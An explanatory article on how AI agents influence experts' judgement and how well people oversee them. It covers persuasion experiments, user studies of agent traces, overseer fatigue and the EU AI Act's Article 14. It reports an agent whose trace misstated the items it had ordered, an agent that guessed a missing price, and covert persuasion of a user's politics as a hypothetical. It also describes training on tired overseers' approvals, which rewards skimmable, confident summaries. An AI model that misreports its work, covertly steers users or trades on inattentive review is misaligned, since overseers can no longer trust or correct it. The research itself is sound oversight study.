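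The analysts may even have benefited from using AI. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, a cooperative would be better off with an analyst who follows the agent than with one who works alone.

The harm is easier to see across many analyses than in one. If two analysts work separately and are equally likely to choose either option in each of four decisions, they will make the same four choices 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. If they instead use agents that favor the same options, and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time, they will agree on any one decision with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, and on all four about 33% of the time. Somebody comparing their reports would think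 two experts had independently reached the same approach, when much of the agreement came from one model.

This could happen without a coin flip or a hidden instruction. When an agent with no assigned side did the same task, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry in particular about AI safety research, where an agent's leanings could determine part of the analysis that people later use to judge agents.

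### How far to trust the trial

Researchers register an analysis plan so that they can't choose the most impressive measure after seeing the results. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after 17 of the 50 participants had started. The late registration matters for the borderline results, but it can't explain the main one. Even if all 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would have followed it about 79% of the time, which is still an effect of about 58 points.

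The bigger limits come from the trial's setup. Everyone did the same task with artificial data, and no farm depended on the answer. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. An agronomist might have had firmer views about what to measure. The agent also had instructions to take a side, whereas an ordinary agent might mention both options if the user asked. Participants seldom asked, though, and in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

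It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. People tend to stay close to the first figure or proposal they hear (*anchoring*). The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as the students. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted they had judged the property on its merits. A confident human colleague who spoke first might also have strongly influenced the Greenfields analysts, though a colleague can't work with thousands of analysts at once, as an AI agent can.

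Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) contrasts the result with the usual assumption that an agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The researchers suggest that an agent could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering its own. Both ideas are easy to try. Asking first would help with the 77% of decisions in which the agent spoke first, but judging by the switching result, stating a view is weak protection once the agent disagrees.

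### How persuasive AI is when it tries

The analysts' agent was only making an honest case as part of its work. Other experiments measure how persuasive AI can be when persuasion is the whole task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

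The experts then used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The AI still had an advantage after the coaching, and the experts could match it only when the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from supplying more information faster. The gap might be smaller face to face, where people don't have to type their replies.

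*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive.

An assistant might also try to change its user's politics slowly, by arguing against the user's views whenever they came up and never admitting that it was trying to persuade. AI has succeeded in persuasion experiments, but that is weak evidence of how well this slow approach would work.

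The trial with analysts is also weak evidence about covert influence on users' political views. Its agent was covert only in that nobody knew a coin flip had chosen its side. The agent openly stated its preference and gave reasons, on a question the analyst had to answer within the hour. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet on how to weight the farms, whereas a user may have held the same political views for years.

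The trial is more informative about small decisions that a personal assistant raises and helps to settle at the same moment. A user who asks the assistant which of two appointments to move is in much the same position as the analysts.

### Checking what an agent did

Some of an agent's work has a right answer, so a careful user should be able to catch mistakes in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people trying to do this. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and displays a *trace*, a running list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents.

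In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family with two children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

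Even the pizza order, the easiest task, went wrong once. The basket contained two items, but the trace, which was the agent's own account of what it had done, recorded three. The participant checked the agent's work against the trace and believed it.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited the evidence for each claim, and a *specification* listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The designs were tested on different tasks, so these figures are only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart makes it easy to see that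 the agent's plan was sensible, but the agent can still get a detail wrong, such as a price.

For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the ordinary trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

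| Result | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

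Accuracy rose by two correct judgements out of 48, and neither involved catching an error. People caught errors somewhat faster with the new display but missed just as many.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning to look again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. But each condition had only 11 missed errors, and the 95% interval for the increase in confidence runs from almost nothing to very large, so this needs a bigger study.

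The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had mistakenly reported it as met. A display built from records of what the agent did, like the evidence graph for AgentMonBench's monitors, might avoid some of these wrong ticks. The study also let people browse freely, and many redid the task themselves. That probably made both displays look better than they would in daily life, where redoing the task defeats the purpose of having an agent.

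Participants did like seeing the agent's assumptions, such as that the family did not live in Washington State and so could not get residents' prices. Such an assumption is less an error than a decision the user might have made differently, like the choices in the Greenfields analysis. Listing the assumptions at least shows the user that there was a choice.

### Whether overseeing wears people down

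These studies each lasted about an hour, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time, because using agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them.

The argument starts from the *irony of automation*, a problem described in 1983 by Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial control rooms. When a machine handles the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the details. The operator still has to handle the rare, difficult cases, but is now badly prepared for them. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. Users have to approve actions, follow a long plan and imagine what might go wrong while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

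Developers often train and assess agents on people's approval, which creates a feedback loop when overseers are tired. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on those approvals rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries then make the next overseer less attentive. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as approval is used in place of careful checking.

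There is good reason to think that people accept automated suggestions too readily and that their attention fades, as with the permission requests in Claude Code. Studies find that programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Evidence that agents cause lasting skill loss is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports from users who feel less able to assess their work, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show whether they later became worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

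Fatigue and loss of skill also need different remedies. A break can restore attention, but somebody who has forgotten how to do the analysis needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both.

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent has clear limits on what it may do alone, and presents related actions together for review.
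- Employers plant known errors in the agent's work and check whether overseers catch them. They also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Overseers regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.
- The person who approves the work is not the one who benefits from its approval.

Some of these have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Planting errors would also not reveal what happened in the analysts' trial, because the agent's options contained no errors to catch.

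Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents to read, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They accept that better displays would help but doubt that displays can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise, which fits the results with Magentic-UI. They also don't expect better-aligned agents to make overseers unnecessary, partly because developers use people's preferences to align agents.

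A harder objection is that people often judge better with an agent than without one. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Microsoft sells the product, but the trial was randomised and the task had right answers. This result and the drop in flawed analyses at Greenfields suggest that a somewhat less skilled person with an agent may still do better than a fully skilled person alone.

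This is a good reason to use agents, but it doesn't show that people can oversee them. The figures only describe people while the agent is helping them, so we can't tell whether the same people could catch the agent's mistakes after a year of relying on it. An average improvement can also hide losses where skill matters most. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

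Expertise seems to help people who use it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) describe 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Experience gave the Greenfields analysts no reliable protection, but their task was different. An expert can find the fault in an invalid solution by examining it, but a defensible choice has no such fault to find. Expertise may therefore protect people against an agent's errors but not against its preferences, which would explain both results.

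None of these studies directly tested the claim about lost skills. To do that, researchers would need to follow two groups for months, one working with an agent and one without, and then give both the same faulty work to check.

### What the law asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act relies on human oversight to limit the risks of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to

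- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

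The duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The duty will not cover most of the agents described so far. An agent that hires staff, as Luna did in San Francisco, would probably count as high-risk in the EU, but a personal assistant that moves appointments or an agent that analyses farm data probably would not.

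Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can do it at every decision. The Greenfields analysts would have formally met most of the requirements, since they were trained, had full authority over the analysis, and could have overruled the agent at any time. A warning about automation bias might have made them check the agent's code more carefully, but most of its influence lay elsewhere. A company that wanted independent judgement on the choices the agent influenced most would have to find out what its analysts think before the agent gives its opinion, which Article 14 does not specifically require.
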